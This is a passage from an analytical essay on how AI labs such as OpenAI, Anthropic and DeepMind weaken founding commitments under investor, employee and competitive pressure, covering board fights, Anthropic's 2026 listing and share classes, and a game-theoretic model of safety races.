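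Of all the departures from founding commitments, this one is best explained by investors' claims. The contracts specified the change, the deadline and the money at stake, and OpenAI made the change in time. OpenAI's original plan would also have ended the nonprofit's control. OpenAI dropped that part in May 2025 after talks with two attorneys general, and SoftBank still paid in full, so the funding seems to have depended on uncapped shares rather than on ending the nonprofit's control.

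### Amoral drift

Contracts like these are unusual, and companies often drop social commitments without any investor demanding it in writing. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales offered an explanation for this process, which they called amoral drift, in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (2017). They modeled a public company with many small shareholders who would prefer it to behave well.

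Suppose a company's shares trade at $100, and a bidder offers $110 because the bidder plans to make more money by polluting. One shareholder would give up $30 to prevent the pollution if the choice were hers alone. But there is only a one in 10,000 chance that her shares will decide the outcome, so refusing the offer is worth a third of a cent to her, against a gain of $10 from selling, and she sells. The other shareholders reason the same way. The directors expect this, so they adopt the polluting strategy themselves to keep the bidder away. Hart and Zingales add that many directors believe the law obliges them to maximize shareholder value, which pushes them toward the same strategy even without a bidder.

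Etsy, an online marketplace for handmade goods, also came under investor pressure. It was certified as a B Corporation, a private label for companies that meet social and environmental standards, when it listed its shares in 2015. Two years later the shares were trading below their initial price, and a hedge fund that owned about 2% of the company publicly called for lower costs and a possible sale. In May 2017 Etsy replaced its chief executive, and within two months it had announced layoffs of more than a fifth of its staff. Later that year it decided to give up the certification because keeping it would have meant becoming a public benefit corporation. Its share price then rose for years.

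Etsy replaced its chief executive without a bid from the hedge fund, which fits Hart and Zingales's point that the threat of one is enough. But Etsy was also losing money, and any company might replace its chief executive for that, whatever its purpose. A stock market listing also doesn't always push companies away from a public purpose. The software company Veeva Systems listed in 2013 with an ordinary corporate structure and became a public benefit corporation in 2021, according to ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026).

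OpenAI and Anthropic had no small public shareholders when their early commitments came under strain, so *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review, adapts the theory to private labs. It argues that both companies guarded against the wrong people by weakening ordinary shareholders, who could do little to a private company anyway, while giving valuable shares to employees and suppliers they could not do without. The chapter calls these employees and suppliers superstakeholders. An ordinary investor who dislikes a decision can complain or sell, but researchers can leave for a rival and a cloud provider can switch off the servers.

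Employees of a private company can't sell their shares on an exchange, so they usually have to wait for a tender offer, in which outside investors buy staff shares at an agreed price. In February 2024 OpenAI let employees sell to the investment firm Thrive Capital at a valuation of $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before. In October 2025 employees sold $6.6 billion of shares at a valuation of $500 billion. Employees waiting for such a sale have a personal reason to want high growth forecasts and no disruption.

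The chapter's main evidence is the OpenAI board's failed attempt to fire Altman in November 2023. Most of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, while outside investors were considering whether to back out of a planned tender offer. The chapter describes its account of motives as speculative, and employees could have wanted Altman back out of loyalty or because they thought the board had acted badly. Some employees with shares still object to what their lab is doing. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, quit over safety concerns two months before the company's listing, although he may have kept the shares he had already earned. Anthropic warned investors that it could face low morale and departures if employees felt it was not living up to its values. Employees can therefore pressure a lab either to keep its promises or to break them.

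If shares are the problem, paying staff and suppliers differently might help. The chapter considers giving employees more shares when the lab meets safety goals, and issuing bonds that a company does not have to repay if it keeps to its social aims. Both need someone to measure safety, who would then have a lot of influence over other people's pay. Employee share awards also typically cover about three years, so they would do little about harms that take a decade to appear.

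### Contracts that fall due whatever happens

Long-term compute deals turn the sales a lab hoped for into sales it needs, because suppliers with signed contracts have a right to be paid. Shareholders who hoped for a 15% annual return have no such right.

Labs sign long-term compute contracts partly because they lower the price of each hour of chip time. Anthropic blamed its third-quarter operating loss mainly on compute bought under short-term commitments, which cost significantly more than compute under its multi-year deals, as Nolan reported. But a lab with a long contract has to pay even if its customers go elsewhere. Of the $895.4 billion that Anthropic has committed, $70 billion is due within twelve months, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). That $70 billion is slightly more than a year's revenue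 at the third-quarter rate.

Anthropic could pay the first year's bill from its reserves. Paying the remaining $825 billion or so depends on growth, more fundraising, or contracts it can resell or renegotiate. Raising prices would be difficult, because price cuts and discounts already reduced its third-quarter revenue by about $600 million.

Altman himself has linked OpenAI's contracts to its sales. In November 2025, when the company's revenue was running at about $20 billion a year, he wrote that it was looking at commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years. In the same post, he forecast revenue of hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030. Without sales on that scale, or investors willing to cover the difference, OpenAI could not meet those commitments.

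### Advertising in ChatGPT

In May 2024 Altman told a Harvard audience that he found combining ads with AI "uniquely unsettling". He didn't want to have to work out who had paid to influence a chatbot's answer, and he called advertising "a last resort" for OpenAI. He had not ruled it out, so this was weaker than a founding commitment, but the case is useful because the steps from his reluctance to the launch of ads are unusually easy to follow.

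That December OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, told the Financial Times that the company was considering ads, then clarified that it had no active plans. But in April 2025 The Information reported a forecast that OpenAI would earn $1 billion from its free users in 2026 and about $25 billion in 2029. A month later OpenAI hired Fidji Simo, who had helped build Facebook's mobile advertising business, to run its products. In June Altman said he was "not totally against" ads and liked the ones on Instagram.

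OpenAI announced its first ads in January 2026 and began testing them in the United States in February. They appeared below ChatGPT's answers for adults on the free plan and the cheapest paid plan. OpenAI promised to label the ads, keep them from influencing answers, and not sell users' conversations to advertisers. By late March, only weeks into the test, the ads were bringing in money at a rate of more than $100 million a year, Reuters reported. This was under 1% of OpenAI's 2025 revenue and a tenth of the ad revenue the forecast had assumed for 2026.

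The revenue forecast came at least nine months before the product, as one would expect if investors' expectations were shaping the plan. OpenAI said ads would let more people use its tools for little or no money. Only about 5% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users were paying in late 2025, and each of the others cost money to serve. A nonprofit with that many users would also have needed income. Compute costs can therefore explain why OpenAI wanted some revenue from free users, but a target of $25 billion makes more sense as part of a growth plan for investors.

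In December 2025, after Google released a strong new model, Altman declared a "code red" and postponed work on advertising so that staff could improve ChatGPT. OpenAI feared losing the users it hoped to show ads to.

In February 2026, Anthropic promised to keep Claude free of ads, though it said it would explain its reasons if it ever had to revisit the decision. Anthropic's investors want growth as much as OpenAI's do, but most of its revenue comes from businesses, so it gave up little revenue by making the promise. A lab's customers seem to determine which of its principles conflict with earning the revenue its investors expect.

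Zoë Hitzig, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI when the test began, expected the first ads to follow the company's rules. She worried about later versions, because OpenAI was building a business with strong incentives to override those rules. The forecast gives her argument some force, since strict limits on where ads appear would cost more in lost revenue for a business that has to produce $25 billion than for a test that brings in $100 million.

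### Anthropic's prospectus and listing

An initial public offering (IPO) is a company's first sale of shares to the public. ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) reported that Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each on November 19, 2026, raising a record $81.3 billion.

Anthropic had to publish a prospectus, a legal document in which a company describes its finances and risks to potential investors. It reported revenue of $33.2 billion for the first nine months of 2026, 13 times as much as a year earlier. Its operating loss for the period was about $1.26 billion ($693 million in the first half and $567 million in the third quarter), or less than four cents for every dollar of sales. Its net loss was $104 billion, but $94 billion of that was an accounting charge, mostly because notes that convert into Anthropic shares had become more valuable.

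The cover of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) restates the ordinary duty of a public benefit corporation to "balance" mission and profit, and doesn't say that the mission comes first. Delaware courts generally defer to directors on how to strike this balance, and the people a public benefit corporation is supposed to benefit can't sue it. Directors may therefore put safety ahead of profit without much fear of shareholders' lawsuits, but nobody outside the company can make them do so.

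Shareholders also have little power to force the opposite choice. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board, and a company owned by the seven founders holds a single share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. An investor with 2% could not do to Anthropic what the hedge fund did to Etsy. Hart and Zingales recommended unequal voting rights for this purpose, but the arrangement protects the mission only as long as the founders want it to.

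Anthropic raised a record sum in its IPO. It sold more shares than it had planned two days earlier, at a price above its estimated range of $70 to $78. Some analysts had expected its structure to put buyers off. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that the public benefit status could lead some investors to discount the stock, and PitchBook (2026) gave Anthropic's governance its own score in judging the likely price. If investors did discount the stock, the discount was too small to prevent the record raise.

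Anthropic also warned buyers that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). Companies have to disclose serious risks when they sell shares, so this is closer to a legal precaution than a promise. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes another warning, that the models might develop too quickly for adequate safety measures. Anthropic listed safety incidents, regulatory intervention and damage to its reputation and business as possible results, but did not list a pause.

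In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic tries to sound as normal as possible in its filing, playing down both the danger of AI and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He reads its core business plan as using AI to build better AI, and says the company tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it fails at this. If Mowshowitz is right, Anthropic could not slow this work down for safety reasons without departing from what it told its shareholders. On the day of the listing, more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters to demand a ban on using AI to build better AI.

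OpenAI has moved toward a listing more slowly. It filed confidential paperwork in June 2026, when its valuation was $852 billion, but said a listing might take a while because some things it wanted to do were "likely easier as a private company." O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*, does not report what those things were. By July there were reports of a delay until 2027 (Brookhart, Huang and Patel, 2026, *Anthropic 3Q26 Profit Over $1B*). OpenAI's heavy spending makes it harder to avoid raising money from public investors, even if the company expects them to limit its choices.

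### Can revenue make a lab more independent?

A lab that earns enough to cover its costs doesn't need to sell more shares, so it can disappoint shareholders without losing money it needs. Revenue can also pay for safety research that no donor would fund. Anthropic sees its own commercial success as helping safety. A spokesperson told Nolan that the company wanted to show "it’s possible to build AI carefully and succeed commercially", and to make safety something that AI companies compete on.

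Anthropic's finances give some support to the argument that revenue can make a lab less dependent on investors. Its operations produced $3.9 billion in cash in the first half of 2026, and at the end of September it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit. But it then raised another $81.3 billion and kept its very large compute commitments. Revenue makes a lab less dependent on investors only if its spending plans grow more slowly than its income, and so far the plans have grown as fast as income.

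Earning revenue also makes a lab dependent on its customers. Anthropic's five largest customers supplied about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and nearly half of its revenue came through marketplaces run by its competitors Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Customers can also make their own demands, as the US government did in February 2026 when it sought to use Claude for any lawful purpose, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic refused. President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and the Department of War designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

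Anthropic dropped its general pause pledge in the same month, with the same investors and the same bank balance. Investor pressure can fully explain both decisions only if investors cared much more about a pause than about government contracts. They may well have, since a pause would threaten all of the company's future growth, while the refusal put a limited part of its sales at risk.

Decisions that cost a lab money when it has plenty would help show whether revenue makes it independent or investors' expectations still determine its choices. If revenue brings independence, a lab with positive cash flow and founders in control should accept such costs more often as it grows. It might delay a profitable model or drop a large customer, even in the months before a share sale. If investors' expectations determine its choices, its reserves should make little difference, and it should loosen its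 rules as funding deadlines and quarterly results approach. More revenue and a bigger safety budget would not settle the question, because both sides expect them.

Anthropic must now report its results every quarter, which will make some of this easier to check. If it keeps publishing the share of revenue that comes from customers who break its rules, outsiders could see whether that share falls. The share of compute that goes to safety research would be more informative than the amount spent on it, because a growing company can spend more on safety every year while giving it a smaller share of its compute. Securities law does not specifically require Anthropic to disclose how much of its compute goes to safety research.

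## How founders and mission boards lost control

At OpenAI, the people whose job was to guard the mission lost control much more clearly than the founders did. Most of the nonprofit's directors who tried to remove Altman in 2023 lost their seats within days, while Altman and Brockman, both co-founders, still run the company. A common account of the labs' history, in which idealists found a lab and lose control after investors arrive, doesn't distinguish between these two groups.

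The distinction matters because a founder may be the person a mission board exists to restrain. If a pledge was broken because founders or the board lost control, the founders who made it or the board that guarded it should have objected. Control of a lab depends on more than votes and board seats. A board may have the legal right to fire a chief executive but be unable to do it if he would take staff or money that the lab can't replace.

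### DeepMind's bid for independence

DeepMind's founders had the most bargaining power just before they sold the lab to Google. Facebook was also interested in it, and the founders got Google to promise an ethics board and a ban on military use. Once Google owned the shares, it could decide how long to keep those promises.

DeepMind's founders spent years trying to regain some of that power. In May 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported that they had proposed, among other ideas, a legal structure used by nonprofits, because they thought no single company should control AI as powerful as they hoped to build. Google ended the talks, and DeepMind's managers told their staff about it that spring.

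Google had voting control of DeepMind and also funded it. DeepMind lost about £477 million in 2019, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, wrote off £1.1 billion of the lab's debt. DeepMind's researchers could have resigned together, but they would have needed a new backer willing to lose hundreds of millions of pounds a year, and they would have had to leave behind their code and Google's chips.

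Hassabis kept his job and in 2023 took a bigger one as head of the merged Google DeepMind, but he had lost the power to refuse Google. He isn't on record objecting when Google dropped its weapons pledge in 2025, and he co-wrote the post defending the change. He may have changed his mind, or judged that an executive can't publicly oppose his employer and stay. The founders clearly feared what one company might do with their technology, but it's much less clear that an independent DeepMind would have kept the promise on military use.

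### Musk's demand for control of OpenAI

By the summer of 2017, OpenAI's leaders, including Musk, agreed that they needed a for-profit company. They then spent about six weeks arguing over who would control it. According to emails OpenAI published, Musk wanted to be chief executive, own between 50% and 60% of the equity, and appoint four directors, with three seats for Brockman, Sutskever and Altman. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", but that this would change quickly as the board grew to 12 or 16 people and his share of the votes fell to about a quarter.

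Musk's own rules made it less certain that his majority would shrink. Adding a director would have required the consent of all but one of the existing directors, so any two could have blocked a newcomer. Musk would have appointed four directors, who could therefore have preserved his majority.

Brockman and Sutskever came close to accepting. On September 20 they wrote to Musk and Altman that the terms could leave Musk with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", regardless of his current intentions. They admitted avoiding the subject partly because they were thinking about their own financial returns. They also told Altman that they didn't understand why he wanted the CEO title so much, since his stated reasons kept changing. Musk replied nine minutes later that the discussions were over and that he would stop funding OpenAI until they committed to staying.

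In early 2018 Elon Musk proposed folding OpenAI into his car company, Tesla, which he said could give it a billion-dollar budget. The staff didn't want to work there, and he resigned as co-chair in February.

Musk had modest formal power, because a nonprofit has no shares and a co-chair can't order a merger. His power came mainly from his money, which OpenAI replaced, first with other donors and then with Microsoft. Sutskever and the research team won because they would have been harder to replace.

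Musk's case is the clearest example of a founder losing control, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI stopped being an ordinary nonprofit. In September 2017 he had his wealth manager register a public benefit corporation as OpenAI's proposed new form. His later complaints have some basis, because in the email that ended the talks he told the others to leave or to "continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit". But he objected to a for-profit much more strongly after it had succeeded without him than he did in 2019, when OpenAI sent him the draft announcement of the capped-profit company. By OpenAI's account, his only comment then was that the announcement should make clear he had no financial interest in the company.

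There is also little reason to think a victory for Musk would have protected the mission. xAI, which he controlled from the start, gave up its benefit-corporation status after about a year.

### The firing and return of Altman

In November 2015, before OpenAI was announced, Altman told Musk that its bylaws would require the board's consent to release any technology that "potentially compromises the safety of humanity". By 2023 the nonprofit's board also controlled a large company and could fire its chief executive without asking investors or staff.

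The board had shrunk to six people that year, after Hoffman, Zilis and a third director left and the remaining directors did not agree on replacements. The six were Altman, Brockman, Sutskever and three outsiders: the technology executive Adam D'Angelo, the entrepreneur Tasha McCauley and the policy researcher Helen Toner. Sutskever later testified that for at least a year he had considered removing Altman, and that he had waited until most of the board was not obviously friendly with Altman.

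On Friday, November 17, Sutskever and the three outsiders fired Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They also removed Brockman as chairman, and he resigned that day.

Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, had no seat on the board and learned of Altman's firing only minutes before the public did. It couldn't overrule the directors, but it ran the servers and had rights to OpenAI's technology. On Monday its chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research team at Microsoft. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board resigned, and saying Microsoft had assured them it had jobs for all of them. Sutskever signed too, and said he regretted his part in the firing.

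The employees also had money at stake. Thrive Capital had been about to lead a purchase of staff shares that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion, and the sale was in doubt without Altman.

The threat was effective even against directors who cared only about the mission. If nearly everyone moved to Microsoft, the same people would build the same systems at a company with no nonprofit above it, and the board would govern an organization with almost no staff. DeepMind's researchers had never had a backer ready to take them in like this. Altman returned as chief executive four days after he was fired. Of the directors who had voted against him, only D'Angelo kept his seat. Altman rejoined the board in March 2024.

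These events fit the argument in *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* that employees and suppliers can overpower a board. But the directors also weakened their own position by never telling the staff in detail what Altman had been less than candid about, which gave employees little reason to side with them. A board with a documented case and a successor the staff respected might have held out longer.

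The episode is also weaker evidence about safety than people often suppose. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that an independent review attributed the firing to a breakdown in trust, not to concern about AI safety. Toner said afterwards that the aim was to make OpenAI better able to achieve its mission. Both accounts can be true, because a board that depends on the chief executive for information can't supervise safety if it doesn't believe him. OpenAI didn't break a particular pledge that week, but it lost most of the directors who had been willing to confront its management, two years before it asked the board to approve a new structure.

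### OpenAI's 2025 restructuring

Altman was on the nonprofit's board when it agreed to the restructuring of October 2025. The nonprofit received 26% of the company, Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. The nonprofit also got a warrant, which entitles it to more shares if the share price is more than ten times higher after 15 years.

Investors had made much of their funding depend on the change. But OpenAI also needed two attorneys general not to oppose it. State attorneys general supervise charities, so Delaware, where OpenAI is registered, and California, where it is based, could have gone to court to block the deal. Neither had any shares or votes. They had something OpenAI could not get elsewhere, at a time when a long court fight would have cost it billions of dollars in funding, and they used it to obtain conditions:

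- The Foundation appoints and removes every director of the company.
- On safety and security questions, the company's directors may consider only the mission, and not shareholders' returns.
- The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation. It can order changes to safety procedures and halt a model's release, even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds.
- The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the Foundation's board but not on the company's.
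- OpenAI must tell the attorneys general in advance about major changes to its governance.

The rule on safety questions is stricter than a public benefit corporation's usual duty to balance competing interests. So on paper, the people charged with protecting OpenAI's mission have some clearer powers than they had in 2023.

They may find these powers hard to use. Many of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, and Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Under OpenAI's safety framework, an internal group assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards, then Altman or someone he designates decides whether to release it. To block a release, Kolter's committee has to overrule that decision. Staff and investors might then rebel as they did in 2023, though staff would have less reason to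 resign over a delayed product than over the loss of a popular chief executive. This time the directors could also cite an agreement with two state governments.

No director of the nonprofit publicly opposed the restructuring, which is some evidence that the board had not lost control. But the directors most likely to object had left in 2023, and the remaining board may have consented because its members knew how their predecessors had lost their seats.

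### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's founders set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust to prevent part of this problem. The company's board chose the first trustees. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors, according to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*.

The Trust's main power is to elect and remove four of Anthropic's seven directors. It also receives advance notice of certain actions, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model, so that its directors can try to stop them. The trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). A trustee who thought a new model was too dangerous to release could not block the release. The Trust would have to persuade or replace its directors, who would then have to win a vote.

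So far the Trust has barely had a majority on the board. *Amoral Drift* calculated that the Trust would gain the right to elect a majority by 2025 at the latest, but it has one only when those seats are filled. The appointment of Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, brought the Trust's directors to four in April 2026. One of the four, Jay Kreps, resigned in May, and his seat was still empty in early October, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). For at least four months, then, the board had three directors from the Trust and three others, and the company's rules at the time let Dario Amodei, the chief executive, break a tie.

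Anthropic dropped its general pause pledge in February 2026, before Narasimhan joined. No trustee seems to have objected publicly. The episode doesn't show how a board with a majority chosen by the Trust would have acted.

Lawyers writing for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance explained in 2023 that a large enough majority of stockholders could change Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust without the trustees' consent, and that the required majority would grow over time. They called this a failsafe for stockholders. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* raises the worry that if the threshold is low, a few big investors could get rid of the Trust whenever it got in their way. loops found no such override in Anthropic's certificate of incorporation and concluded that it must be in the trust agreement. That agreement was not public, so outsiders couldn't tell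 how large the majority had to be or whose shares counted toward it.

Enforcement also has a gap. The company and long-standing groups of stockholders can sue the trustees. *Amoral Drift* observes that shareholders might well sue trustees who hurt the company but have no reason to sue trustees who let it do something unsafe and profitable.

The stock market listing in November 2026 rearranged these powers. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) describes five classes of stock:

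| Class | Holder | Votes | Share of profits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | The public, founders and other investors | One per share, at most 49.9% in total | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% on general matters | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
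| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the board | No |

The Class F share lets any four of Anthropic's seven founders decide a general shareholder vote, according to *Anthropic IPO Live* (Wise, 2026). If the founders can't reach a majority, the share's votes follow those of the Class A holders. Without this share, the founders would have had little say. Dario Amodei owns only about 2% of the company, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*.

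The Trust kept its four seats in the listing, so outside investors lost the most control. Before the listing, holders of preferred stock, typically investors, elected one director. The founders' share now controls that seat as well as the two that the Amodei siblings occupy. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the Trust's share has no expiry date, whereas the founders' share lapses once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. A founder who quits Anthropic or sells too many shares can lose a place in the group, so the Trust may outlast the founders' control.

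Until then, the founders have a strong position against the Trust as well. Mowshowitz reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the Trust. This makes the Trust a better defense against investors than against Anthropic's own leaders. It would be weakest in a conflict like OpenAI's in 2023, when nearly all the staff sided with the chief executive against the directors. Such an alliance at Anthropic could use its votes, without having to threaten to leave as OpenAI's staff did.

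Whether this is a flaw depends on who cares more about the mission. Anthropic says in its filing that the founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety. Its four trustees in October were a global health executive, a national security expert, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. They may be better at noticing a conflict of interest than at judging whether a model is dangerous, and the founders could be right to overrule them about that danger. But a company that relies on its founders' judgment has no protection if the founders change their minds, and they were in charge when Anthropic dropped the pause pledge.

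### Who leaves and who stays

Control can also shift without a vote, because people who object to a decision often resign. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman pointed out that the members who care most about an organization's quality tend to leave first when it declines. They would also have complained most effectively, so each departure makes further decline easier.

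Suppose a lab has 100 employees and 60 of them would fight to keep a pledge. If 20 of them resign, the defenders fall from 60% of the staff to 50%. If the lab then hires 400 people, a quarter of whom would defend the pledge, the share drops to 29%. It would have dropped to 32% even if nobody had resigned. In a fast-growing lab, hiring changes the share of defenders far more than resignations do. Nolan reports that Anthropic, which drew most of its early employees from the AI safety community, has at times struggled to preserve its safety-conscious culture while growing past 5,000 people.

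Resignations matter more when the people leaving had authority. Dario Amodei was OpenAI's vice president of research and Daniela Amodei its vice president of safety and policy when they left with the other founders of Anthropic. They had doubted that OpenAI's leaders took safety seriously enough, and their departure left those leaders with fewer senior colleagues to challenge them. In May 2024 Leike and Sutskever announced their resignations within hours of each other. OpenAI then dissolved their team, which had its own claim on the company's compute, and spread its work across other groups.

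Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 fits this pattern less well. He was a researcher, and there's no sign that he had much say over the company's policies. His exit did more to give Anthropic a potential outside critic than to change who made its decisions.

The main argument against treating departures purely as a loss is that people who leave can object publicly, while employees who stay usually argue in private. Coxon's resignation made headlines around the world, and he spoke at the protest outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day of its listing. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, later co-founded an organization that sets safety benchmarks for AI companies. He told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company most likely to "get everyone killed".

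OpenAI evidently thought criticism from former employees could hurt it. Until May 2024 it asked departing staff to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Altman apologized after Vox reported the terms, and OpenAI dropped them.

Former staff may also have affected the 2025 restructuring. That April, about ten of them joined academics and others in a letter asking the two attorneys general to keep the nonprofit in control of OpenAI. The former staff were free to make this case because they no longer worked there. Less than two weeks later, OpenAI abandoned its plan to end the nonprofit's control. The letter may have made little difference, since the company credited its talks with civic leaders and the attorneys general, who had their own reasons to act.

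Leaving a lab can also give people more power. Anthropic's founders went from advising OpenAI's leaders to running a frontier lab. Reuters reported at the time that during the November 2023 crisis, OpenAI's directors asked Dario Amodei whether he would replace Altman and merge the two companies. He declined, so having former colleagues in charge of a rival lab didn't help the board keep control.

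Paul Christiano, who led work on aligning language models at OpenAI until he left in 2021, joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September 2026. Stokel-Walker reports that he also attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer.

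## How rivals' conduct weakens a lab's pledges

Anthropic's founders were still in charge when the company dropped its general pause pledge in February 2026, and they blamed the situation other labs had created. Anthropic wrote in the new policy that if one developer paused while the rest carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Researchers call this pressure "race dynamics", in which each developer becomes less cautious because others may get ahead.

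### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much safety competing teams would choose. Each team has a random level of skill at building AI, between 0 and $m$, and then chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its skill minus its safety level. The team with the highest score builds the first AI.

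That AI works with probability $s$ and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at $1-e$, where $e$ measures enmity. At $e=1$, the team thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster, and at $e=0$, it doesn't care who wins.

Suppose nobody knows how skilled any team is, including their own. (Armstrong and colleagues thought this was nearly true of AI research at the time, since organizations knew their resources but not how hard the problem was.) Suppose also that all $n$ teams have chosen the same safety level $s$, and one considers lowering its own by a tiny amount $\varepsilon$.

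- Its chance of winning rises by $\varepsilon/m$. If $m$ is large, the teams differ a lot in skill, so a slightly faster team rarely overtakes anyone.
- Winning is worth $s$ to the team and letting a rival win is worth $s(1-e)$, so overtaking a rival gains it $se$. The expected benefit of the cut is $\varepsilon se/m$.
- The team already had a $1/n$ chance of winning, and in those cases the cut adds $\varepsilon$ to the risk of disaster. The expected cost is $\varepsilon/n$.

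Teams keep cutting while the benefit exceeds the cost. They stop when $se/m = 1/n$, and since safety can't go above 1, they settle at

$$s = \min\left(1, \frac{m}{ne}\right).$$

| Teams ($n$) | Spread of skill ($m$) | Enmity ($e$) | Safety chosen | Chance of disaster |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% |
| 5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
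| 5 | 2 | 1 | 0.4 | 60% |

More teams make things worse because a team in a crowded field probably will not win anyway, so it has less to lose by taking risks.

With two teams and $m=e=1$, each has a 25% chance of winning safely. Both would prefer that both take full precautions, since each would then have a 50% chance. But if one team then cut its safety to 0.9, its chance of a safe win would rise to about 54%, and its rival would have a reason to respond.

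Knowing more about rivals makes the race more dangerous in most versions of the model. Suppose everyone can see that the leading team is ahead by $\Delta$. If the leader's safety level is $s$, the second team must lower its own to $s-\Delta$ to overtake. This is worth doing if $s-\Delta$ is more than $s(1-e)$, or equivalently if $s$ is above $\Delta/e$. The leader therefore has to keep its safety at or below $\Delta/e$, so it can be less careful the closer its rival is. With two teams and $m=e=1$, the average chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%.

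The assumptions of Armstrong and colleagues can be used to calculate what happens when one team binds itself in advance, as a lab tries to do with a pledge, though they don't consider this case themselves. If one of two teams makes an unbreakable pledge to take full precautions, with $m=e=1$ and no information about skill, its rival's best reply is a safety level of about 0.82, up from 0.5, because the rival no longer has to cut safety so far to get ahead. The chance of disaster falls from 50% to 12%, and the pledging team's own chance of a safe win rises from 25% to 33%. That chance would rise further, to about 43%, if the team could break its pledge once its rival had settled on 0.82.

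A binding pledge can make a single rival more careful, but it does little in a crowded race. With five teams, the four without a pledge still compete with one another and settle at a level of care near 0.25, and the careful team wins about one time in 5,000.

### What the model leaves out

The 2013 model has one round, one prize and no customers. Real labs release AI models every few months, so they can see some of what their rivals do and respond to it. They also have customers, some of whom will pay for safety.

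*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) describes a race with many rounds. Firms share a market in proportion to their speed, and a firm that skips precautions may get caught, in which case nobody uses its products. *To regulate or not* (2019) gives the payoffs for any number of firms. Suppose two firms share a market worth $12 billion a year, precautions cost $1 billion, and a careless firm works twice as fast. If both are careful, each makes $5 billion. If one turns careless, it makes $8 billion unless it gets caught, so carelessness lowers its expected profit once the chance of getting caught exceeds 37.5%. The example leaves out the prize for finishing first, which could be large enough to make carelessness worthwhile even when exposure is likely.

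The 2013 model also omits regulation. In the two-team example, a law requiring safety of at least 0.8 would raise each team's chance of a safe win from 25% to 40%. Both teams would be better off, so a company can sincerely ask for rules that it won't follow unless its rivals have to follow them too.

Dario Amodei thinks the labs' need to recruit staff also works against a race to the bottom. He hopes for a "race to the top", in which one lab's higher safety standards lead rivals to adopt similar ones. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that when a candidate joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice. He admits that the strategy works best for the leading company, and that leading speeds up the whole field. In *On Dario's Second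 Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that Anthropic is therefore drawing its rivals into two races, one to raise safety standards and one to develop AI faster. He thinks the safety gains don't justify the added speed if the standards at the "top" are still too low.

### Anthropic's pause pledge

In its September 2023 policy, Anthropic sorted models into safety levels, loosely based on the US government's levels for handling dangerous germs. Each level paired dangerous abilities with the safeguards they required. Claude 2, the company's model at the time, was at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse, for example with biological weapons, or showed early signs of being able to replicate itself without human help.

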